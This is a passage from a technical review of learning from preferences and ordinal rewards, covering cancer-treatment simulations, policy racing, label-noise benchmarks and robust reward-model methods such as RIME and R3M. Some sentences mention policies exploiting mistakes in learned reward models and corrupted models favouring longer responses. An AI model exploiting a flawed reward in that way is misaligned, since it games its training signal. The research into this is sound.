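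With more actions to choose from, the preference-based method found a good policy significantly more often than the older method, and usually needed fewer simulated steps. Its best success rate stayed about the same from 3 actions to 17, while the older method's fell. The success rate also fell for a third method, which used the same ranking model but learned only from preferences for a proven best action, so the benefit came from the extra preference pairs, not the ranking model.

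This result doesn't show that comparisons beat scores, because all three methods started from the same averaged returns and none learned from the sizes of those returns. A method that fitted the averages directly would also have used every action in every state, but the experiment didn't include one.

In preliminary tests, Cheng and colleagues counted how often each action won instead of averaging, and got similar results. They also tried simulating only two actions per state, which was less efficient because simulations of several actions in one state can be reused across pairs. With five actions, ten sets of runs can give 20 preferences if they cover every action in two states, but at most 5 if they cover one pair in each of five states.

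### The cancer-treatment study

Cheng and colleagues then turned to the simulated cancer treatment in which an earlier designer had given a patient's death a reward of −60. A patient's state consists of the tumour's size $Y$ and the drug's toxicity $X$. Each month for six months, the policy chooses one of four doses. A higher dose shrinks the tumour but raises the toxicity, and both affect the chance of dying that month:

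$$1 - \exp\left(-e^{-4 + X + Y}\right)$$

If $X$ and $Y$ are both 1, the patient has about a 13 per cent chance of dying.

Cheng and colleagues replaced the numerical reward with rules for comparing two courses of treatment. A course that the patient survives beats one that the patient doesn't. If the patient dies in both, there is no preference. If the patient survives both, one course is preferred only if it does at least as well on both the worst toxicity and the final tumour size, and better on at least one. Neither is preferred, therefore, if one leaves a smaller tumour but causes worse toxicity. For each pair of doses, the method simulates ten pairs of courses and records a preference if one dose's courses are preferred significantly more often.

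The policy was trained on 1,000 simulated patients and tested on 200 new ones. No random mixture of constant doses could match it on both toxicity and tumour size. The patients' death rate was also significantly lower under the policy than under any constant dose or random dosing.

The study added no noise to the rewards or the doses. It compared the learned policy only with fixed or random rules, so it shows that an agent can learn a useful policy without numerical rewards, but not how that policy would compare with one trained on those rewards.

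### Racing policies against each other

A learner that tries many candidate policies has to decide how many episodes to run for each. *Hoeffding and Bernstein Races for Selecting Policies in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search* (Heidrich-Meisner and Igel, 2009) treats this as a race. Its evolutionary search generates a batch of policies, keeps the best few and generates the next batch from them. This selection depends on which policies are the best few, but not on how much better they are than the rest.

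After $t$ episodes, a policy's true mean return lies within

$$R\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t}}$$

of its average with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $R$ is the range of possible returns. The race keeps a policy once its interval lies above those of enough rivals, and drops it once its interval lies below those of enough rivals. Only the undecided policies run more episodes.

Heidrich-Meisner and Igel tested this on mountain car, with exact readings of the car's position and speed and with Gaussian noise added to those readings. They added no noise to the rewards or actions. With noisy readings, the racing methods learned fastest and succeeded in more than 80 per cent of trials under all 9 settings tested. A policy-gradient method, which estimates how small changes to the policy affect its return, reached that level under 6 of 12 settings. The evolutionary search without racing reached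 it under all 3 of its settings, so its tolerance of noise didn't depend on racing.

This supports the idea that a search can work from rankings alone, although the rankings here came from averaging numerical returns, not from comparing single episodes.

Preference-based racing, which dates from 2014, does without the averages. It estimates how often policy X beats policy Y by comparing every episode of X with every episode of Y. With $n$ episodes of each, the estimated win rate is within

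$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true one with probability at least $1-\delta$. A pair is settled once this interval excludes one half. The race then ranks policies by how many others each one beats more than half the time.

Because preferences can form cycles, there may be no single best policy. The goal of the race is therefore to find the Smith set, the smallest non-empty group in which every member beats every policy outside the group. For example, if a policy W that always returns 0 competes with X, Y and Z from the earlier cycle, all three beat W. No smaller group beats everything outside it, so the Smith set is X, Y and Z.

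If the race must keep three or more of these policies, it keeps the whole Smith set. If it must keep fewer, every policy it keeps comes from that set. This is because each member of the set beats every outsider, and so beats more policies than any outsider can. The guarantee covers only win rates, not mean returns, and it holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that the race allows enough episodes and no two policies are exactly evenly matched.

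The algorithm's designers compared their preference-based race with the score-based race on artificial returns. Each race had to find the best five of ten options with at most 300 draws per option. In one test, each return was a fixed true value plus normally distributed noise with mean zero. In the other, each return was 0 or 1 with equal chance, plus a fixed bonus that differed between options. The preference-based race needed far fewer draws in both tests and was usually at least as accurate.

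The data-processing inequality implies that the score-based race used the returns inefficiently, and in the normal test the likely cause is its confidence interval. The designers set $R$ to 8, so if we ignore small differences in the two races' confidence levels, each score interval extended $8c$ on either side of the average. Two such intervals separate only when the averages differ by more than $16c$. If the standard deviation is 1, a small gap $\Delta$ moves the win rate by about $0.28\Delta$, so the preference-based race can tell the pair apart at a gap of about $3.5c$. The score-based race therefore needs about 20 times as many draws. If its intervals had used the true standard deviation, they would have extended only $2c$ on either side, and it could have told the pair apart at a gap of $4c$.

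The other test suits comparisons unusually well. Suppose the bonuses are 0.02 and 0.01. The option with the larger bonus wins whenever the two coin flips match and half the time when they don't, so it wins 75 per cent of comparisons. Separating the average returns by two standard errors would take about 20,000 draws of each option. But a learner given the rule that generates the returns can calculate the bonus exactly from a single return of 1.02.

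The designers also used preference-based racing to search for cancer-treatment policies, and this time the comparison included learners trained on the numerical reward. They again added no noise to the reward. Sarsa, a standard numerical algorithm, learned fastest as measured by that reward. But with fewer than 4,000 training episodes, the preference-based policies kept more patients alive.

The designers then made deaths rarer, cutting the monthly risk at $X = Y = 1$ from about 13 per cent to 0.7 per cent. The preference-based policies earned no more numerical reward than constant or random doses, but they had the highest survival rates. The preference rules put survival first, while under the numerical reward other outcomes could make up for a death. The two kinds of learner were trained toward different goals, so comparing their results doesn't test noise tolerance.

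### Fitting scores instead of comparisons

Christiano and colleagues compared scores and preferences more directly. In one variant of their method, a program gave the reward model each clip's true total reward, and the model learned to predict it by minimising squared error. The standard version learned from comparisons of the same true totals. Neither the scores nor the comparisons contained added noise.

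On the simulated robots, comparisons worked much better than scores when results were averaged over five runs with 700 labels per task. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the scores were hard to predict because the rewards varied so much in scale. Squared error makes this worse, since an error of 100 adds 10,000 times as much to the loss as an error of 1.

On the Atari games, with 5,500 labels and usually three runs, scores and preferences gave significantly different results, but neither was consistently better. The researchers had clipped the Atari rewards, so the model effectively had to predict only their sign. They considered clipping unsuitable for the robot tasks, where the relative sizes of rewards matter.

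The contrast supports their explanation, because comparisons had a consistent advantage only where the scores had an awkward scale. But comparisons may not have been the best remedy, since the experiment did not test standardising the robot scores before fitting them or using a loss less sensitive to large errors.

### Ordinal rewards

Zap and colleagues deliberately changed the scale of the rewards. Their ordinal version of Q-learning sorts rewards into ordered levels instead of adding up their values. For each state and action, it estimates how often each reward level will follow, giving later rewards less weight. It then picks the action whose rewards most often beat those of the other actions.

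The experiments compared an ordinal learner with ordinary Q-learning on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, and Acrobot, in which a two-part pendulum must swing its tip above a line. Q-learning received either the original rewards or rewards altered by subtracting the lowest reward and dividing by 100. This kept the order of the rewards, so it did not affect the ordinal learner. The experiments added no random noise to the rewards or actions.

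On Acrobot with neural networks, the numerical learner with the original rewards was ahead of the ordinal learner after 160 training episodes. After 1,000 episodes, both succeeded in nearly every episode, while the numerical learner with altered rewards succeeded only 60 per cent of the time. On CartPole, the altered rewards slowed the numerical learner at first, but all three learners performed about equally well after 1,000 episodes.

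The original Acrobot reward is −1 per step and 0 on reaching the goal. Adding 1 and dividing by 100 changes it to 0 per step and 0.01 at the goal. With discounting, reaching the goal sooner is still better, but the differences in value between good and bad actions are now tiny. Rescaling the rewards would undo the division by 100. The ordinal learner saves the designer from choosing a scale, but in the end it did no better than a numerical learner with a well-chosen one.

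Joppen and Fürnkranz found a clearer advantage for ordinal rewards in seven video games. They modified Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses a move by simulating what might follow it and averaging the outcomes. Their ordinal version instead scores each move by how often its outcomes beat those of the other moves. Enemies and objects could behave randomly, but the researchers added no noise to the scores or actions.

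Each program played each game with four simulation budgets, which made 28 test settings. The ordinal search had an average rank of 1.9 among the six programs, significantly better than the ordinary search's 3.1. The advantage varied between games. With the largest budget, both won every game of Whackamole, but the ordinal search averaged 72.5 points against 44.4. In Boulderchase, the ordinal search won 62.5 per cent of games and the ordinary search won 75 per cent.

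The ordinary search had to average scores on an arbitrary scale. Joppen and Fürnkranz scored lost games between 0 and 1/3, unfinished games between 1/3 and 2/3, and won games above 2/3, using the points to set the position within each range. They acknowledge that a different conversion would change the ordinary search's results and could probably improve them. The ordinal search gives the same results under any conversion that preserves the order.

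An older preference-based search in the test also used only the order of outcomes, but its average rank was 4.3, worse than ordinary averaging. It explores two moves at every position to obtain its comparisons, so a search ten moves deep visits 1,023 positions, while the ordinary search visits ten. The ordinal search follows a single path, stores each outcome and compares it with all the earlier ones. Ignoring magnitudes was therefore not enough to produce the gain, because the computation needed to obtain the comparisons also mattered.

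### Ratings and comparisons with added noise

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tested noisy ratings and comparisons in ten simulated control environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. They derived ratings from 1 to 10 and comparisons from the true returns of short clips. They then added Gaussian noise to the underlying values, which shifted the ratings and reversed some comparisons, mostly between clips with similar returns. The reward model learned from ratings by minimising squared error and from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model.

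As the noise increased, agreement with the true reward fell for both reward models. In the two robot tasks for which the paper plots this most fully, it fell more for ratings and comparisons than for descriptive feedback, which gives a value to a whole group of similar states and actions. Metz and colleagues conclude that their results challenge the assumption that comparisons are better.

Gaussian noise favoured squared error, and the experiment had none of the rare outliers that would have favoured comparisons. But Metz and colleagues left out pairs with nearly equal returns, which should have helped the comparisons.

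The reward model's agreement with the true reward also poorly predicted how well the trained agent performed. Moderate noise sometimes improved the agent even though it made the reward model less accurate, especially when the feedback consisted of corrected behaviour. The researchers suggest that noise discouraged the model from relying on pairs that were almost equal.

Some of the same researchers later trained reward models on four kinds of feedback, separately and together. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, used preferences, ratings, demonstrations and stops, which are moments when a supervisor interrupts the agent. Their model doesn't treat a rating as an exact number. It assumes that a trajectory gets rating $k$ when its value, plus some random error, falls between two thresholds:

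$$P(\text{rating} = k) = F(\psi_k - R) - F(\psi_{k-1} - R)$$

Here $R$ is the trajectory's return, $\psi_{k-1}$ and $\psi_k$ are the thresholds, and $F$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. If the thresholds for "fair" are 0 and 2, a trajectory with a return of 1 has a 46 per cent chance of being rated "fair". The thresholds needn't be evenly spaced, so this model mainly uses order, as a preference does.

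With clean feedback and equal numbers of judgements, preferences gave better policies than ratings in three small grid worlds, but worse ones in Acrobot, CartPole and a lunar-landing task. Baur and colleagues then corrupted the feedback without accounting for this in the model. They made the simulated judge of preferences more erratic than the model assumed, and added Gaussian noise to each trajectory's value before assigning its rating. The table shows the results in two of the grid worlds, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is close to the best possible.

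| Grid world | Feedback | Clean | Corrupted | Performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | Preferences | 59.2 | 46.9 | 79% |
| Cliff | Ratings | 41.1 | 29.6 | 72% |
| Sparse rewards | Preferences | 80.0 | 20.0 | 25% |
| Sparse rewards | Ratings | 58.8 | 30.0 | 51% |

With corrupted feedback, policies trained on preferences kept slightly more of their performance in the first grid world, and policies trained on ratings kept much more in the second. Each result with corrupted feedback is an average over ten runs with a standard error of 12 to 15 points, so even the larger difference could be due to chance. The two kinds of corruption also weren't matched in size, so it is hard to say which signal tolerates more noise.

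Combining several signals helped much more than choosing between ratings and preferences. A model trained on all four kinds of feedback scored 100 in both grid worlds when the feedback was clean. It still scored about 90 when only the preferences were corrupt, and 100 when only the ratings were. Corrupt demonstrations cut its scores in the two worlds to 38 and 50. Part of this resilience may come from having more feedback in total, since the combined model received the full amount of every kind.

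### The missing experiment

None of these experiments corrupts one set of rewards and compares preference learning with a numerical learner designed for noisy rewards. Metz and colleagues came close, but their numerical learner used squared error. Baur and colleagues used a rating model that is more tolerant of noise, but corrupted the ratings and preferences in different ways.

The missing experiment would start with a fixed set of trajectories and one corrupted copy of their returns. Four reward models would learn from that copy:

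- one that minimises squared error on standardised returns
- one that uses Huber regression, which limits the influence of large errors
- one that compares each return once
- one that compares every return with many others.

The models would use the same network, and the same algorithm would train a policy on each. The policies would be compared by their true expected return, over enough runs to detect modest differences.

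A test comparing scores with preferences would need at least four conditions: Gaussian noise, rare outliers, rare large returns that are real, and noise that differs between states. Squared error should do best under Gaussian noise. With rare outliers, both kinds of comparison should beat squared error, but perhaps not Huber regression.

Some numerical method must do at least as well as derived preferences here, but the experiment is worth running because that method may not be Huber regression with a neural network. Elicited preferences would need a separate test, in which people score some clips and compare others, spending the same total time judging clips for each reward model.

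## How much error in the preferences can learning absorb?

If labelling errors are random and affect fewer than half of the labels, enough data will still show which of two behaviours is better. The amount needed varies widely. A 10 per cent error rate more than halved the performance of one simulated robot trained on about 2,000 comparisons, but reward models for chatbot responses kept improving with more data even when a third of their labels were wrong.

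### From noisy scores to wrong labels

Suppose a program derives preferences from scores that have independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the true returns of two behaviours differ by $\Delta$, the label is wrong with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)$$

The table compares this with a judge who gets 20 per cent of labels wrong regardless of the gap. The last two columns show the average return lost by choosing the behaviour labelled as better. Gaps and losses are in units of $\sigma$.

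| True gap | Wrong labels from score noise | Loss from score noise | Loss from constant 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 24% | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.2% | 0.01 | 0.80 |

Noise in the scores makes labels nearly random for pairs with the closest scores, but choosing the wrong option in those pairs does little harm. Mistakes on pairs with very different scores would do a lot of harm, but they are very rare. If labels are instead wrong at a constant rate, the expected loss keeps growing with the gap between the scores.

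The overall error rate depends on which pairs the learner compares. If the true returns are normally distributed with standard deviation $\tau$, the share of wrong labels is $\arctan(\sigma/\tau)/\pi$. This share is 15 per cent when the noise is half the spread of the true returns, 25 per cent when the two are equal, and 35 per cent when the noise is twice the spread. A good agent produces many pairs with similar returns, so the error rate can rise during training even though the sensor is no worse.

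Rare outliers in the rewards instead cause label errors at a constant rate. The earlier fault, which adds 500 to the reward of 2 per cent of episodes, makes about 2 per cent of labels wrong for any true gap below 500.

### Flips at a constant rate

Let $p$ be the probability that a judge prefers A to B, and let $e$ be the chance that the recorded label is the opposite of what the judge meant. The recorded preference for A then has probability

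$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives $p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)(p - \tfrac12)$. The flips pull every win rate towards 50 per cent, but most labels still favour the better behaviour as long as $e$ is below one half. At exactly one half, the labels contain no information. Above that, most labels favour the worse behaviour, and more data makes the learner more likely to prefer it.

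When a pair is nearly even, label errors multiply the win rate's distance from one half by $1-2e$ but hardly change its variance. The number of labels needed therefore grows as $1/(1-2e)^2$.

| Flip rate $e$ | Recorded win rate when the true rate is 90% | Labels needed for a near-even pair, relative to no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 1.56 times |
| 0.2 | 74% | 2.78 times |
| 0.3 | 66% | 6.25 times |
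| 0.4 | 58% | 25 times |
| 0.45 | 54% | 100 times |

If the true win rate is 55 per cent, establishing the winner by two standard errors takes about 400 labels without flips and about 2,500 when the flip rate $e$ is 0.3. Clear pairs need far fewer labels. If flips are the only source of error, the same margin takes about 2 labels at a flip rate of 0.1, 7 at 0.2 and 21 at 0.3.

Estimates of real error rates cover most of this range. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most annotation noise between 5 and 20 per cent. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites a widely used set of chatbot comparisons on which researchers and hired annotators agreed 63 per cent of the time. If every pair has a right answer and both groups make independent mistakes at the same rate $e$, they agree with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$, so 63 per cent agreement implies an error rate of about 25 per cent.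 In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) asked five students with no knowledge of robotics to judge a simulated robot's backflips, and nearly 40 per cent of their labels contradicted an expert's reward function. Some of these disagreements may reflect different criteria rather than mistakes.

A single constant error rate is also a simplification. *CleanRM* (2026) points out that people's labels are consistent when a response ignores explicit instructions, but vary more when one response is more practical and the other more empathetic.

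### Distorted reward magnitudes

Flips can distort the fitted rewards even without reversing any majority, because an uncorrected Bradley–Terry model treats the recorded win rate as the true one. With $e = 0.1$, a true win rate of 90 per cent is recorded as 82 per cent, and the fitted gap falls from 2.20 to 1.52. A true win rate of 99 per cent is recorded as 89.2 per cent, and the gap falls from 4.60 to 2.11. Very small gaps shrink by only about a fifth. A gap measured directly cannot exceed $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$, because even an option that would always win without flips loses one recorded comparison in ten.

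Shrinking every gap by the same factor would leave the best policy unchanged, unless training also penalises something else, such as departing from the original model. Uneven shrinking can change the best policy even without such a penalty. Suppose a delivery robot gains 2.20 for each parcel that arrives on time and 4.60 for avoiding a collision, relative to a baseline run. One route avoids a collision, worth 4.60, and another delivers two parcels on time but hits something, worth 4.40. If the judge has compared each outcome only with the baseline, the fitted values are 2.11 for the first route and $2 \times 1.52 \approx 3.03$ for the second, so the robot takes the route with the collision.

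Comparing the two outcomes with each other largely fixes the problem in this example. With equal numbers of labels for all three pairs, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry values are 2.61 for avoiding a collision and 1.27 for delivering a parcel on time. Both are still too small, but their ratio is almost right, and the robot takes the safer route.

### The simulated teachers of B-Pref

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark to measure what different judging errors do to a trained agent. Real people would be too slow for repeated tests, so a program compares clips using the task's true reward. There are six versions of this simulated teacher:

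- Oracle always prefers the clip with the higher total reward.
- Stoc chooses at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it errs mostly on close pairs.
- Mistake reverses the Oracle's answer 10 per cent of the time.
- Skip refuses to answer if neither clip earns enough reward.
- Equal declares a tie if the two totals are close.
- Myopic gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next, so later steps count for more.

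The thresholds for Skip and Equal are a tenth of the current policy's average return over a clip of the same length. Myopic puts about two-thirds of the weight on the last ten steps of a 50-step clip.

Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms, PrefPPO and PEBBLE, on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. PrefPPO reimplements Christiano and colleagues' method. PEBBLE first explores without any reward, then recalculates the rewards of all its stored experience whenever the reward model changes. Both algorithms learned fairly well from Oracle, Skip and Equal, but often poorly from Mistake and Stoc.

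On Quadruped, a four-legged robot, Lee and colleagues found that Skip and Equal were more useful than Oracle. A likely reason for Equal's advantage is that it declares a tie when two clips differ only trivially, which pulls their fitted values together, while Oracle still picks a winner with complete confidence, which pushes them apart.

Stoc errs mostly on pairs of clips with similar total rewards. These errors should be relatively harmless, but almost all the pairs an untrained agent produces are this close. If two early clips earn totals of 0.5 and 0.2, Stoc picks the worse one 43 per cent of the time. Frequent errors early in training may explain why Stoc damages learning so much.

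Cheng, Xiong and colleagues later ran PEBBLE with most of these teachers and with higher rates of reversed labels. The table gives average returns for the two walking robots and success rates for the two robot-arm tasks, over five runs each.

| Task | Oracle | Equal | Skip | Myopic | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 877 | 931 | 904 | 763 | 749 | 490 | 230 |
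| Quadruped | 620 | 743 | 776 | 623 | 292 | 171 | 125 |
| Button Press | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 22% | 18% |
| Hammer | 37% | 53% | 55% | 48% | 37% | 20% | 16% |

Performance on Button Press drops only slightly at 10 per cent error but collapses at 20 per cent. On Quadruped, the return falls by more than half at 10 per cent. Results on Hammer varied so much between runs that the differences among its first five columns mean little. Myopic labels did much less damage than reversed ones, probably because a robot that walks well at the end of a clip was usually walking well at the beginning too.

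### Learning from a fixed dataset

Performance declined more gently in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), where the agent learned only from recorded behaviour. The researchers gave their method 2,000 comparisons per task and reversed up to 20 per cent of them. Across four Quadruped tasks, the average return was 847 with clean labels and fell gradually as the noise increased, but at 20 per cent the method still beat the best competing offline method. On four Walker tasks, performance stayed largely stable and dropped noticeably only at 20 per cent.

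The method has no step for detecting or correcting wrong labels. Before using any preferences, it learns a compact description of where different actions lead. The preferences are then used mainly to choose a direction in that description, although the networks are also fine-tuned. The direction is a list of only 50 numbers for Quadruped and 100 for Walker, so with 2,000 labels, each number depends on many labels and random errors can partly cancel. The simulated teacher also declared ties when returns were close, so the least informative pairs did not receive a confident label.

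When Yang and colleagues raised the noise further, the performance of all the preference-based methods they tested dropped as it approached 50 per cent. They also checked human labels for a task in which a robot hand manipulates a pen. In one dataset, 60 per cent of the labels contradicted the true reward, and in the other, 55 per cent did. They attribute the method's limited performance on this task to the quality of these labels.

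Random flips alone can't explain those figures, because a learner would then tend to acquire the opposite of the intended behaviour, and the trained agents scored 70 and 89 on the two datasets. The people may have applied a different criterion, or the agents may have learned mostly from the recorded behaviour, which the training for this task also encouraged them to imitate. Either way, the scores don't show that the method tolerates an error rate of 60 per cent.

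### Reward models for language models

By far the largest of these measurements comes from *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, which used a large reward model as the judge and trained smaller ones on its comparisons of chatbot responses. The judge compared 300 pairs of responses to each of 1,000 prompts. In the noisy condition, each label was sampled from Bradley–Terry probabilities, and 33.6 per cent of the 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless versions.

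Each trained model then selected the response it ranked highest from as many as 8,192 responses to a new prompt, and the judge scored that response. The best score rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of labels, with both clean and noisy labels. For the smallest model, this curve explained 99.2 per cent of the variation with clean labels and 95.1 per cent with noisy ones. The paper suggests that averaging out the noise takes more samples.

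A good fit shows that learning continues, but the noise may still do harm. Because $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows so slowly, though, wasting data does less harm than one might expect. If the noise only made 300,000 labels as useful as 48,000, a 6.25-fold loss, it would cancel about a quarter of the improvement gained by going from 600 labels to 300,000.

The pattern of errors also helps. All the responses to a prompt came from the same model, so many pairs were probably close in quality, and Bradley–Terry noise flips close pairs most often. The reward model's loss function assumes this kind of error, so these flips don't distort the fitted gaps the way flips at a constant rate do.

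Flipping labels at a constant rate had a less visible effect in Wu's experiments. Wu trained two reward models on about 160,000 human comparisons after swapping between 0 and 50 per cent of the labels at random. Swapping 10 per cent lowered the smaller model's accuracy on new pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, and its accuracy stayed above 61 per cent with 30 per cent swapped. But the average gap between the fitted values of the preferred and rejected responses shrank steadily as more labels were swapped. It had halved by 16.3 per cent for the smaller model and 32.6 per cent for the larger one.

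This is roughly the expected effect of flipping labels. Flipping a fraction $e$ of them preserves the order of the rewards, so accuracy hardly changes, but it multiplies small gaps between rewards by $1-2e$, which is one half when 25 per cent are flipped. The smaller model also relied more on superficial cues. The correlation between a response's length and its fitted reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30 per cent flipped.

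Wu tested whether this mattered in practice by having the corrupted models choose among up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, then grading the choices with a model trained on the original labels. The benefit of choosing shrank as the swap rate rose and disappeared at 50 per cent. But every corrupted model scored its own choices higher as the number of responses grew, so those scores would not have revealed the problem.

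Other experiments with random errors show the same general pattern. In *PaTaRM* (2025), a Bradley–Terry reward model's best benchmark score declined steadily at flip rates of 10 to 20 per cent and fell to chance at 50 per cent. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on ordinal labels, which grade how much better one response is, and replaced some of them with random ones. Accuracy on a standard benchmark was 80.4 per cent with a quarter of the labels random, 75.7 per cent with half random and 53.2 per cent with all random. Making half the labels random is milder than flipping half, because a random choice between two responses is right half the time. Going from a quarter to half random labels lowered accuracy much more on reasoning (from 72.2 to 61.9 per cent) than on safety questions (from 88.5 to 87.8 per cent).

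However, errors on close pairs can be harmful. When Wu reversed every label among the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest gaps, the gap between preferred and rejected responses nearly vanished. Reversing the 30 per cent with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Wu's reversal made the close pairs consistently misleading, whereas score noise only makes them uninformative, since even the closest pairs still get the right label at least half the time.

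### When errors average out

Averaging out random errors requires many labels that bear on the same quantity. To get them, the proof in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* compares every response in a chosen set with every other and ranks the responses by the fraction of comparisons they win. With 300,000 labels, the set can have 774 responses, each compared 773 times. The standard error of a win fraction is then at most 1.8 percentage points, so random errors hardly affect which responses rank near the top.

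The experiment had no such repetition, because each response appeared in only one pair. Any averaging had to happen as the reward model learned what hundreds of thousands of different pairs had in common. This works if the model has too many labels to memorise and treats similar responses alike. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that reward models tend to memorise wrong labels and the policy then exploits the resulting mistakes.

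PEBBLE has far fewer labels to average. On Walker, it receives about 500 in total, in batches of 50. If 20 per cent are wrong, the first reward model learns from about 40 right labels and 10 wrong ones, and a neural network can fit all 50. The policy then trains for 20,000 steps on a reward that contains those errors before the next batch arrives.

The errors also stay fixed while the policy trains, so gathering more experience doesn't cancel them. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues prove that if the fitted reward is off by at most $\delta$ per step, the estimated long-run value of an action can be off by as much as $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, that is $100\delta$. They observed that the mistaken values could wipe out what the agent had learned while exploring. The next batch of questions concerns clips from the damaged policy, which may be less informative. A fixed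 dataset avoids this feedback loop, which may partly explain why Yang and colleagues saw a gentler decline.

If too little data were the only problem, more labels should fix it. The earlier calculation suggests that, for a judge who is otherwise always right, a 20 per cent flip rate requires about three times as many labels as a 10 per cent rate, so doubling PEBBLE's labels should recover much of the difference but not all of it. On Walker it did, raising the return at 20 per cent from 490 to 656, compared with 749 at 10 per cent. On Button Press, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues doubled the labels from 10,000 to 20,000, but the success rate rose only from 22 to 26 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for 10,000 labels at a 10 per cent flip rate.

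## Which methods learn from unreliable preferences, and when do they fail?

Several methods learn well even when up to 30 per cent of the preferences are wrong at random. Most of them reduce the influence of labels that contradict what the reward model has already learned. This can backfire when the errors follow a pattern, because the model may learn the pattern and then treat correct labels as mistakes.

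### Filtering suspect labels

RIME (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) adds a label filter to PEBBLE. The filter relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. A label is therefore more likely to be wrong if a partly trained reward model assigns it a very low probability.

The filter looks at each label's loss, $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the current reward model gives to the recorded choice. Suppose that every correct label has a loss of at most $\rho$. The model then gives the right answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, which leaves at most $1-e^{-\rho}$ for the wrong one. A wrong label therefore has a loss of at least

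$$-\ln(1-e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.1, correct labels have losses of 0.1 or less and wrong ones have losses of at least 2.35, so the two groups are easy to separate.

In practice, nobody knows which labels are correct, so RIME takes $\rho$ from the labels it kept in the previous update. It then sorts the labels as follows:

1. It keeps labels whose loss is below $-\ln\rho + \rho/2$ plus a tolerance, which shrinks during training from three standard deviations of the losses to one. The tolerance protects correct labels about behaviour that the model hasn't seen before.
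2. It reverses labels whose loss is above 6.9, which means that the model gives them less than one chance in a thousand.
3. It ignores the rest.

An untrained reward model gives every label a probability of about one half, so at first the filter can't tell correct labels from wrong ones. RIME therefore gives the reward model a warm start. Before any preferences arrive, the agent explores to earn a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, and the reward model learns to predict that bonus. When the preferences start, RIME keeps the policy, the value estimates and the reward model. PEBBLE keeps only the policy, and its agent soon loses much of what it learned while exploring.

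Cheng, Xiong and colleagues designed RIME for cases where every label is equally likely to be wrong. The table shows their results with 30 per cent of labels reversed. The middle column gives results for a simpler filter, which drops the labels with the largest losses, up to 30 per cent of the labels. That limit matches the true error rate.

| Task | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with the simpler filter | RIME |
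|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (return) | 431 | 572 | 741 |
| Quadruped (return) | 125 | 295 | 301 |
| Button Press (success) | 22% | 74% | 80% |
| Hammer (success) | 9% | 38% | 59% |

RIME did not help on every task. On Cheetah, a simulated running robot, it averaged 602 over five error rates and PEBBLE averaged 605.

When labels are scarce, the warm start and the filter work much better together than alone. On Walker, with 1,000 labels, the warm start alone raised the return from 431 to 483 and the filter alone raised it to 457, but together they raised it to 741. With 20,000 labels on Button Press, however, the filter alone raised the success rate from 22 to 65 per cent. RIME still needs more labels as errors increase. With 500 labels on Walker, its return at 30 per cent error was 493.

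RIME also learned repeated backflips from 100 labels by the five students mentioned earlier, while PEBBLE did much worse. If the students' error rate of nearly 40 per cent had come from independent random flips, each label would have carried at most 0.03 bits about the reward, or about 3 bits in total, which seems too little to learn a backflip. More likely, the disagreements were concentrated on close pairs or reflected a different idea of a good backflip.

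### An error term for each comparison

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, propose a method called R3M that doesn't have to decide which labels to drop. It adds a separate error term $\delta_i$ to the Bradley–Terry model for each comparison:

$$P(\text{label } i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(g_i+\delta_i)}}$$

Here $g_i$ is the fitted value of the chosen behaviour minus that of the rejected one. A large $\delta_i$ explains a surprising label as a mistake, so the fitted values don't have to change as much. To stop the model from explaining everything this way, training adds a penalty of $\lambda|\delta_i|$ to the loss. The best error term then has a simple formula:

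$$\delta_i = \max\!\big(0,\ \log(1/\lambda - 1) - g_i\big)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the logarithm is 0. If the model ranks the two behaviours as the label does, $\delta_i$ is 0 and training proceeds as usual. If the model's fitted value for the rejected behaviour is higher by 3, $\delta_i$ is 3, which raises the label's predicted probability from 0.05 to 0.5. This reduces the size of the label's gradient on the fitted values from 0.95 to 0.5. In general, the size of this gradient never exceeds $\lambda$. R3M therefore limits the influence of an unlikely label much as Huber regression limits the influence of an outlying score.

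The method assumes that only a few comparisons have large errors. Bukharin and colleagues prove, for one-step choices among a finite number of options, that the squared error of the fitted rewards is at most proportional to

$$\frac{s + m}{n}$$

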